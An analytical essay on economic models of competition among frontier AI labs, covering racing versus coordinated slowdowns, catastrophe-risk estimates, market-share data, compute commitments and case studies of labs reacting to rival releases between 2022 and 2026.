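In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm can change its speed at any time, and safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Disaster can occur once the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and the hazard grows with how far ahead it is.

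Only the leader's technology creates danger, so a laggard can catch up without adding to the risk. In the cooperative equilibrium, the laggard always goes at full speed. The leader may pause until safety research or the laggard catches up, but only if it isn't too far beyond the safe level and expects the laggard to slow down after catching up. Once both firms are level at the edge of what is safe, they advance together at the speed of safety research.

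Whether firms cooperate depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1. When the effective hazard (a constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable) is below 0.5, firms that are level with each other can't sustain a permanent slowdown, or "pacing". Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing isn't.

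At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a leader loses about 1.5% of its expected profit if it waits for a rival that will race regardless. It gives up its lead for a short period of safety. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because racing then offers less extra growth.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If models become visible only after six months, a firm in this example can race in secret for that long and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of danger, firms can't sustain pacing if the delay exceeds a certain length. Early disclosure to outside evaluators could therefore help a lab that wants its rivals to slow down, by showing them that it isn't racing in secret.

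### Racing against a common speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the harm from racing. Its model covers a "takeoff period" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but is exposed to danger for longer.

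| Case | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, arrival date has no effect on the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's own result is how racing labs compare with labs under a common rule, which sets the research share that maximises the labs' joint profit. When Gan assumed a 25% probability of catastrophe for racing labs, the common rule reduced it to 4%.

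Under the common rule, labs accept another month of delay if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds to the industry and because arriving a month earlier improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. Gan chose the value of a head start so that labs would race at the assumed speed. At that value, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

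If the labs' arrival dates did not affect the prize, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule would disappear. But if each lab first had to count all the hazard from its own research, the contest for the prize would account for only 39% of the difference. Labs race this fast only when they both compete for the prize and ignore most of the danger, because ignoring the danger makes them give more weight to everything they gain from speed.

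Under the formula for the prize, the pressure to hurry also depends on how close the labs are. With only two labs and Gan's other values, the better odds of winning from arriving a month earlier raise a lab's expected payoff by about 2.3% if it is level with its rival, 1.9% if it is two years behind, and 0.8% if it is two years ahead. Closing a large gap would therefore put much more pressure on the leader and only slightly more on the laggard.

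Requiring more safety work would reduce the danger, but labs would offset some of the benefit by doing more capability research. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule on its own, the other two would cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the probability would fall to 57%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to have little effect on speed, since it commits six companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop.

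Each lab in the model chooses one research share for the whole period, so the model can't show how a leader would respond if a rival suddenly caught up. The results also depend on safety knowledge growing with time. If the labs learned nothing about safety by waiting, delay would only prolong the danger, and they wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### An AI race in the laboratory

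Direct evidence on how competitors trade speed against safety is scarce. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a game about a race between two technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 points more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending in each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

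A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it in half of the rounds faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%. Players chose Unsafe more often in it than in the other two, but the difference was no longer significant in a regression that accounted for earlier moves in the race.

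They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. After a player chose Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002 and 0.001 in the two full versions of the analysis).

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, being a step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and 21% in the other (p = 0.113). Only the first result was statistically significant. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, being further ahead was instead associated with more Unsafe choices. In simpler versions that average over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly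 more often, if anything.

Players' positions also depended on their own earlier choices, because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe. Players inclined to take risks were therefore more likely to be in front, which could hide a tendency for players to take more risks after falling behind. The version of the analysis with the significant result partly corrects for this by including each player's first move.

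The evidence that players copy their opponents has a similar problem, because two players in a pair share a history and have already influenced each other. In a further analysis that allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe choices than others, the link between a player's choice and the opponent's last move falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The rules also gave laggards a reason to choose Unsafe besides fear of losing. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra points without risk. A real lab that trailed its rivals could still cause an accident that might also harm the leader and the public. In the experiment, one player's Unsafe choices could never cause a setback for the other, so the results can't show whether people become more careful when a disaster would hurt everyone.

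## Which model fits frontier AI labs, and what does it predict?

The models differ on who speeds up because they rest on different assumptions about profits, copying, costs and information. Data from 2026 can help check some of those assumptions, although much of the evidence comes from one online marketplace and one company's accounts.

### What is it worth to be ahead?

The escape-competition effect is strong only if staying level is much less profitable than getting ahead. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this, using weekly sales of 358 models from 41 developers on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. A model's weights don't change after release, so a fall in its share of revenue mostly reflects the alternatives available to buyers.

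The median frontier model lost half its share on OpenRouter within twelve weeks of its initial rise, and 96% within a year. Among 28 frontier models still in use after a year, newer models from rivals accounted for about four fifths of the loss. The developer's own newer models accounted for between a tenth and a third, and price changes for almost nothing. OpenRouter grew so fast that the median model's dollar revenue fell by only 8%. If the market had grown at the slower pace of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, it would have fallen by between 67% and 78%.

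The effect of a single rival release is less certain. In the twelve weeks after a rival launched a model of similar or greater capability, a model's usage share fell by 57% on average (0.84 in logarithms). But the share had already been falling by about 0.05 a week in logarithms, and twelve more weeks at that rate would have cut it by 45%. Subtracting this earlier trend doesn't isolate the effect of the release either, because comparable releases came more than once every two weeks and earlier ones probably caused much of the trend. There is stronger evidence that rival releases take share from existing models, since newer rival models gained most of the share that older ones lost.

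Labs seldom respond by cutting prices. Zhang and colleagues found that the list price of a closed model changes in less than 5% of the months it is on sale. The price of a given level of capability still falls by about 70% a year, because new models offer more for the money. Profit margins on open-weight models can be estimated by comparing the developer's price with that of the cheapest other company running the same weights. If that company charges roughly what the computing costs, the developer's margin is 73% of its price in the median daily comparison, but typically only 10% for DeepSeek and 19% for Moonshot. No such comparison is possible for closed models. Level labs are therefore probably not in the price war at the extreme end of the one-step model, though some open-weight developers may be close to it.

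A lead is valuable even without a price war. Suppose three labs are equally capable, each with 27% of the market, and other models have the remaining 19%. In the table, which is based on Zhang and colleagues' demand estimates, one lab moves ahead or falls behind while the others stay where they are. Each step is 0.3 standard deviations of capability, or about three and a half months of frontier progress.

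| Lab's position | Market share | Gain from one more step |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps behind | 7% | 7 points |
| One step behind | 14% | 13 points |
| Level | 27% | 19 points |
| One step ahead | 46% | 20 points |
| Two steps ahead | 66% | 16 points |

If profit follows market share, a lab tied with its rival has more to gain from its next step than a laggard does, as in the step-by-step models. But a lab one step ahead has as much to gain as a tied lab, whereas in the version of those models that limits leads to one step, the leader does no research. Catching up would therefore give the laggard more incentive to advance without changing the leader's reward much. These figures cover only the immediate gain, and a lead may also be worth something later.

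OpenRouter's customers are mostly application developers, who can switch models by changing one line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts switch more slowly, so a lab that depends on them loses less when a rival catches up.

### How fast do laggards catch up?

Spillover between labs comes through papers, staff moves, released weights and distillation (training a model on the outputs of the leader's model). The measured gap between leader and laggard reflects all these channels as well as the laggard's own research. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and spring 2026. At the frontier's average pace, the lag fell from about nine months to four and a half, close to Epoch AI's May estimate of four months.

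Leads over other top developers also shrink, but more slowly than a model's market share. Zhang and colleagues examined 47 occasions when a developer's release sharply improved its position relative to the average of the five leading developers. The gain was equivalent to about six months of frontier progress at first, about four months after half a year, and a little over two months after a year. The rate of decline is uncertain, but rivals clearly do not copy the leader's last step immediately, which contradicts the one-step model's assumption.

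Copying may also help least when a laggard is nearly level. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between two countries in which the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. Even if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are assumptions from a scenario, and the 81% follows from them. Still, the model shows how a laggard could get close cheaply by copying and then need a large research budget of its own to draw level.

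In Gan's model of competing labs, perfect copying, where every lab publishes its capability research immediately, would end the contest. No lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own work, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual open-weight releases fall well short of this because they come late and leave much of the research private.

### How quickly can spending change?

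Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing capacity than it uses. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company's November share prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. About $71 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $452 billion before the end of 2030.

Much of this is hard to get out of. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that about $214 billion of a slightly earlier total depends on conditions or comes with termination rights. Some contracts are much more flexible. Anthropic rents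 capacity from SpaceX, which owns a rival lab, for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026).

Labs can sign new computing contracts faster than they can get out of existing ones. Parekh notes that OpenAI raised its forecast of computing costs through 2030 from $665 billion to about $750 billion within the year. But a large data centre usually takes at least two years to build, so a contract signed in response to a rival's release adds little capacity that year.

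Total computing capacity thus resembles the single payment in Loury's model. But a lab can move chips from serving customers to research and back, and it gives up revenue for as long as the chips stay in research. That lost revenue is a running cost like the one in Lee and Wilde's model. A lab may therefore respond to a faster rival by moving chips into research even if it can't expand its total capacity.

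AI labs spend a lot on computing that they could redirect. Zhang and colleagues use estimates that in 2025 OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and $8.0 billion on running models for users, including $3.5 billion for non-paying users. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, spending on research computing was more than ten times the estimated cost of the final training runs for that year's models. The rest presumably went on experiments and other work that a lab could redirect fairly quickly.

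### Who keeps paying for a laggard?

Fixed costs are an advantage to a lab whose revenue is growing. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on them, mainly because revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity ordered in advance. If a lab lost customers, its fixed costs would take up a larger share of its revenue. Zinner also notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers are its shareholders and lenders. They have a reason to support the company through a bad year, but if they lost confidence, it could lose several kinds of support at once.

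New models also have to recover their training costs quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a training run costing between $100 million and $1 billion pays for itself only if the model is earning roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch. In the table above, a lab one step behind gets about half the sales of a lab level with its rival, but its training run may cost just as much. Investors might tolerate the lower sales if the work also improved the lab's next model, which is one reason a single disappointing release need not drive a lab out of the market.

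The discouragement effect should therefore be stronger for an independent lab than for one inside a company with other profits. Google DeepMind can fall behind for a year without having to persuade new investors that it will recover. But patience doesn't necessarily help a laggard. In Liu and colleagues' model, it motivates a leader to secure its position more than it motivates a laggard to catch up.

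### How many racers are there, and what can they see?

The number of racers depends on the measure used. Six labs had models near the top of Artificial Analysis' index in July, but only three developers held more than 5% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in the year to spring 2026. In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one more reluctant to wait. With two labs, each requires a 5.0-percentage-point reduction in cumulative hazard before it accepts another month of delay. The required reduction rises to 8.3 points with three labs and 10.6 with four.

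That result assumes the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds its own danger, the pressure from the commercial prize in Gan's example peaks at three labs and then declines.

The number of labs also affects how the others respond when one slows down slightly. In Gan's model, if there are two labs, the other slows too. With three, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times what each lab keeps. Otherwise, they speed up or don't respond. Nobody knows these values for real labs, so we can't use the model to predict whether other labs would slow down if one did so slightly.

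Labs see each other's releases, but not the work behind them. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) quotes sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The gap between labs' public models can therefore differ from the gap between their best models. A leader that appears to have lost its advantage may have a better unreleased model and see no reason to hurry its research, though it may still release a model earlier to keep its customers.

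Secrecy makes it harder for labs to slow down together, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also found that if racing is dangerous enough, firms can sustain a slowdown no matter how long their progress stays hidden.

### Does a lead feed on itself?

If AI systems do much of the research, the lab with the best system may improve fastest. In the scenario behind Gan's model, research becomes ten times as fast over an 18-month takeoff, using the same amount of computing power. The second half of the progress takes the last three months. A lab that stayed three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished, so a constant gap in months would become a very large gap in capability.

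The market data don't yet show leads growing by themselves. Zhang and colleagues find that a developer's advantage shrinks after it pulls ahead. But their data cover released models, and any self-reinforcing lead would appear first in the models that labs keep for their own researchers. A developer's overall standing relative to the leaders also predicts its standing six months later almost one for one, so the typical laggard isn't catching up quickly.

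If leads start to grow, Doraszelski's main result, in which the leader reduces its effort, would fit less well than the variant in which knowledge and effort are multiplied together and the leader has a reason to keep its effort up.

### What each kind of model predicts

In the stationary contests of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, no firm is ahead of another, so each event in the table counts as news that a rival is working faster. A lab that has paid up front can respond only when it next commits money. The other columns cover multi-stage races, step-by-step models, preemption games and models in which firms learn from each other's success.

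| Event | Stationary | Multi-stage | Step-by-step | Preemption | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard draws level | Leader speeds up if costs are running; may slow if it paid up front | Both speed up, unless past research keeps paying off without further effort | Both speed up, more so if level labs earn little; laggard slows if one small step could close a wide gap | Both release sooner; spending may not change | Leader speeds up if the laggard's method is better than it expected |
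| Rival overtakes | Same response, since only the rival's speed matters | Labs swap effort levels; total may rise near a finish line | Effort peaks as the rival draws level, then falls | Overtaken lab releases sooner if its next model is nearly ready | Overtaken lab speeds up if it had doubted the method and the rival has far to go |
| Leader extends its lead | Laggard speeds up if costs are running; may slow if it paid up front | Laggard slows; leader also slows if it is patient | Leader slows; laggard slows if it must catch up one step at a time | Laggard gives up if it can't become the favourite; leader can wait | Laggard speeds up only if the good news outweighs its lost position |

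Different economic models suit different decisions. Release dates look most like a preemption game, because rivals keep releasing better AI models, so a finished one loses value the longer a lab holds it back. How labs divide chips and staff fits the multi-stage and step-by-step models, because leads can grow and copying takes months. The choice of total capacity is closer to Loury's model, in which each firm makes a single payment. The learning models matter most when a release shows that a method other labs had doubted works.

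Zhang and colleagues solved a preemption game of this kind for two labs. The frontier advances steadily, and each month a lab can either pay a fixed cost to release its latest model or keep its current one. If a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of annual market revenue, each lab releases four to six times a year, one or two months after its rival. At 4% to 6%, each lab waits five or six months after its rival's release. At 1% to 3%, the labs' best responses keep changing and there is no stable pattern. In every stable case, the labs take turns in the lead instead of releasing together.

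There is some sign of such timing in the data. Anthropic's eight frontier releases came a median of one week after a rival's. Given how often rivals released frontier models, random timing would have put the median at three or four weeks. Eight releases are too few to rule out a coincidence, though, and labs may favour the same times of year.

The incentive to preempt rivals can also lead firms to deploy AI despite the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a firm deploys advanced AI once the technology is valuable enough that the firm would rather move first than second. A worse potential disaster raises the value at which deployment would be worthwhile overall but leaves the threshold for moving first unchanged, so it widens the range of values where firms deploy at an expected loss.

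### Predictions that could fail

A lab that loses its lead should change its release dates, staff assignments and use of chips within weeks, while its total computing capacity changes over years. This prediction would be less credible if labs regularly added large amounts of capacity, beyond what they had already ordered, within a few months of a rival's release, or if their release schedules stayed the same however close their rivals were. Some comparable model appears almost every fortnight, so a quick release after a rival's launch is weak evidence of a reaction unless such releases come sooner than usual.

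The response should be strongest among labs within a few months of each other. When a leader extends its lead, close rivals should keep trying, while distant ones without outside support should withdraw from the frontier or specialise. Distant labs could specialise in uses where capability matters much less than it does in programming. Zhang and colleagues find that a frontier model loses half its share of use in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, while its share in translation shows no measurable decline in the first year. The prediction would be wrong if labs a year behind and without outside support kept spending heavily on general models for programmers.

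It is unclear how far behind a firm must fall before it is discouraged from investing. When Zhang and colleagues let firms vary their investment continuously, a firm only one step behind invested almost nothing. Yet open-weight developers have stayed in the race from further behind and have narrowed the gap. This could be because copying is cheap, or because these developers have motives other than revenue from selling access to their models.

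A lab's withdrawal also does not necessarily reduce the industry's total effort. A lab with years of computing capacity under contract can rent it to a rival, which then uses the chips for its own frontier research. A discouraged lab's cuts should therefore appear first in its research projects and new contracts, and only later in the industry's total computing use.

The learning models predict that a lab's response to a rival's release should depend on how surprising the release is, as well as how far ahead it puts the rival. If two releases put a rival equally far ahead, the one that demonstrates a previously doubted method should redirect more research, including at labs with little hope of taking the lead soon. If labs responded equally to both, that would be evidence against the learning models.

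Finally, level labs should compete mainly by releasing better models. A prolonged series of price cuts on existing closed models would show that product-market competition had become fiercer. In step-by-step innovation models, fiercer competition should increase research by level labs and discourage research by labs that are behind.

### What if labs want more than profit?

Labs don't pursue profit alone. Some leaders believe they will handle powerful AI more safely than a rival would, some want the prestige of being first, and governments may support a lab for national reasons. If these motives outweigh profit, a model built on profits could wrongly predict how labs respond to competition.

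The prediction about total capacity holds up best because it depends on contracts and construction times, which also constrain a lab with a mission. A government could speed things up, though, by pooling the computing power of several companies. The prediction about surprising methods also holds up, since knowing what works is useful whatever a lab wants to achieve.

Prestige may even strengthen the response of level labs. The step models require only that being ahead is much better than being level, and the advantage can be in reputation instead of money. If the public remembers only the first lab to reach a milestone, two level labs have a strong reason to hurry even if both are very profitable.

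It is much less certain that distant laggards will withdraw. A government that fears depending on foreign AI may fund a lab with no prospect of leading, and so may a founder with enough money. The prediction should therefore apply mainly to labs that need outside investors who expect a return.

A safety mission can make a lab more willing to cooperate with rivals or more willing to race them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that firms that count the harm to society as well as their own losses would find it easier to slow down together. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that regards a rival's victory as a disaster lowers its own safety level to keep that rival from winning. Predicting how a lab will respond to a rival therefore requires knowing how much it fears that rival winning, as well as how much it cares about safety.

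People can attribute almost any response to a lab's mission after the fact, so comparing one lab's behavior over time is more informative than comparing different labs. A lab's stated mission rarely changes from month to month, but its position in the race often does. If the lab changes its release schedule or use of chips whenever a rival catches up, the mission alone can't be the reason.

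## What have AI labs done when the gap changed?

If the race models are right, a lab that loses ground should change its release dates and reassign staff within weeks, while its total computing capacity changes over years. Four episodes since 2022 offer a rough test. In the first three, a rival narrowed or reversed the gap with a single release. In the fourth, Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI over several months.

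### Google after ChatGPT

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google was widely seen as the leader in AI research. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of search.

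Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. In April it merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind, and in December it released the first Gemini model. Investment took longer to rise. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported capital spending of $31.5 billion in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024. These totals include offices as well as data centres, so spending on computing may have picked up sooner.

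Preemption models fit the launch of Bard best. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway, but that its version still had a lot of problems in late 2022. So Google seems to have released a product it already had sooner because of ChatGPT. Google may also have held back because a good chatbot could reduce its income from search, a reluctance Reinganum described in established firms. Pichai mentioned only the quality of the product, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

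Google may also have become less careful. Goldman recalls that Gemini produced inaccurate historical images and that Google's AI search summaries told users to eat glue and rocks. Haste could explain these mistakes, but Google might have made them even without rushing, because such products were new to everyone.

Google then spent most of three years trying to catch up. Few independent companies could have paid for that, which supports the prediction that a laggard with profits from other businesses can stay in the race longer.

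### American labs after DeepSeek's R1

A week after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model impressive, said it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and promised to bring some releases forward.

OpenAI had planned its next release before R1 came out. In December it announced that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, would arrive around the end of January, and it launched the model on 31 January. R1 may have affected the terms of the release, however. Three days after R1 came out, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would also get o3-mini, which gave them their first regular access to an OpenAI reasoning model. Developers paid 63% less for o3-mini than for its predecessor, o1-mini, but still about twice what DeepSeek charged for R1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February at the same price as its predecessor.

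Companies announced most of their large spending plans before R1's release or too soon after it for the plans to be a response. Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. On 21 January, one day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. Meta announced a budget of $60 billion to $65 billion on 24 January, before the fall in Nvidia's share price. These companies did not abandon their plans when investors began to doubt that AI would need so many chips.

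R1 also had no obvious effect on investment over a longer period. Mantell and Stewart reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. If rivals' breakthroughs strongly affected total capacity, spending should have departed from its trend after at least some of them. A steady trend could still hide a response if spending would otherwise have slowed.

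The clearest change of direction was OpenAI's release of two open-weight models in August, after Altman said at the end of January that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open-source AI. The learning models can explain why a lab would study R1's methods, but the release looks more like a response to competition for developers who wanted to run models themselves.

### OpenAI's "code red"

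Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Its strong results in mathematics, coding and image tasks put Google ahead of OpenAI by some measures, but ChatGPT still had more users. Goldman reports 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 650 million monthly users for Gemini.

On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). According to Goldman, Altman also promised a new reasoning model the following week that had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

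OpenAI released that model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. The company could not have developed a model from scratch in that time, so Gemini 3 could have affected only the release date and the finishing work. OpenAI charged developers 40% more for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, which it had released a month earlier.

OpenAI reassigned staff within two weeks, which matches the prediction about speed. It is less clear that OpenAI tried harder overall. Moving people from advertising to ChatGPT increased effort on the main product, but delaying agents reduced research in another area. In *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025), Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, described the code red as something many businesses do from time to time. He said it was refreshing "for a company that's doing a bazillion things". OpenAI may therefore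 have needed to reorganise anyway, and Gemini 3 may only have affected the timing.

OpenAI soon resumed the advertising project. By April 2026, it was forecasting that advertisements in its chatbot would bring in $100 billion by 2030, according to Whizy Kim's *The great compute crunch* (2026). The delay to agents may have mattered more, because Anthropic was already popular with software engineers and overtook OpenAI largely by selling them a coding agent. A lab that concentrates on one rival can leave an opening for another, which models with only two firms can't represent.

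### Anthropic moves ahead

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic's revenue had grown by more than 50% since the previous quarter and OpenAI's by 18%. The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

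OpenAI was falling behind in a fast-growing market. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. The technological gap was much smaller than the commercial one, since the companies' best models were often within a point of each other on Artificial Analysis' index.

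Wheatley connects the departure of several senior OpenAI executives with the company's shift towards agents that automate business work. OpenAI launched a new generation of models in July and told investors that its growth had accelerated since then. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the best available model for software engineering and several other kinds of work, and then two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna.

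Anthropic pulled ahead gradually, so there is no single date from which to measure OpenAI's reaction. But OpenAI pursued the business customers and programmers who had made Anthropic successful, as we would expect from a laggard that thinks it can still catch up.

A shortage of computing power made a price war unlikely. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that can't serve all the customers willing to pay its current price has little reason to lower it. The step-by-step models leave out capacity limits, which can keep level firms profitable even when their products are close substitutes.

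### Did the leader ease off?

Anthropic kept expanding after it moved ahead. Its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI started from a higher level. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

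The fourfold growth rate doesn't show that a lead makes a lab spend more, because Anthropic was behind for most of the period it covers. Some of the expansion also predates the lead. Anthropic announced a $50 billion data-centre plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company as the more cautious spender, saying it was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", according to Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In April, OpenAI told investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. The following week, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios'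 *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Companies don't usually negotiate a contract of that size in a week, so the deal may not have been a response to OpenAI, despite the timing.

Actual spending also seems to have run ahead of plans. Whizy Kim reports that in April, OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend a combined $65 billion or slightly less on training and running models in 2026. If OpenAI's share was the $50 billion Brockman mentioned, Anthropic's was about $15 billion, and it then spent nearly two thirds of that in a single quarter. The estimates may not cover exactly the same costs.

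This is hard to reconcile with the simplest one-step model, in which the leader does no research, and with Doraszelski's main result, in which a leader relies partly on its past work. It fits models in which a leader with rivals close behind keeps working to stay ahead. But labs also use computing to serve customers. Parekh quotes a report that Amodei attributed Anthropic's growing need for computing power to its rapid sales growth. A leader could therefore spend far more on computing without putting more effort into research.

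### Laggards that changed course

No major lab has clearly left the frontier because it fell behind, but some large companies have become less eager to lead. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (August 2026) noted that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable with others taking the lead. They increasingly wanted to direct customers to whichever model suited a task at a reasonable price. Both companies still had teams trying to build frontier models, though Siegler thought they were trying less hard than others.

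The discouragement effect may explain part of this, but Microsoft and Amazon also own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sell them computing capacity. Microsoft and Amazon profit when those labs succeed, so they have less to gain from beating them. Standard race models assume that rivals don't own stakes in each other.

SpaceX still develops its own models but, as predicted of a laggard, also rents computing capacity to a rival, Anthropic.

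Google shows that a laggard can catch up. Siegler wrote in August that it had fallen behind again, after some people had worried that it was pulling away, but by late October it was back in first place on Artificial Analysis' index. Chinese developers have also stayed in the race, with much less revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. They have kept going even though open-weight models fell slightly further behind the best closed ones between October 2025 and spring 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart.

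### What would the labs have done anyway?

Measuring the effect of a rival's release requires knowing what the lab would have done without it, and these episodes have no comparison case. All the leading labs saw the same releases at about the same time, customers were already demanding more, and each new model had been in development for months before the event that supposedly prompted it. For example, OpenAI released o3-mini soon after R1, but it had announced the schedule in December, before R1 came out.

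The evidence about motives is also limited. Accounts of the code red memo come partly from leakers, who choose what to reveal, and executives have their own reasons for describing a decision as bold, routine or responsible. The four episodes are well known because something dramatic happened, whereas a rival's release that changed nobody's plans would have left little to report. Labs therefore probably react less often than these episodes suggest.

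Data on many releases avoid some of these problems. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. On its scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

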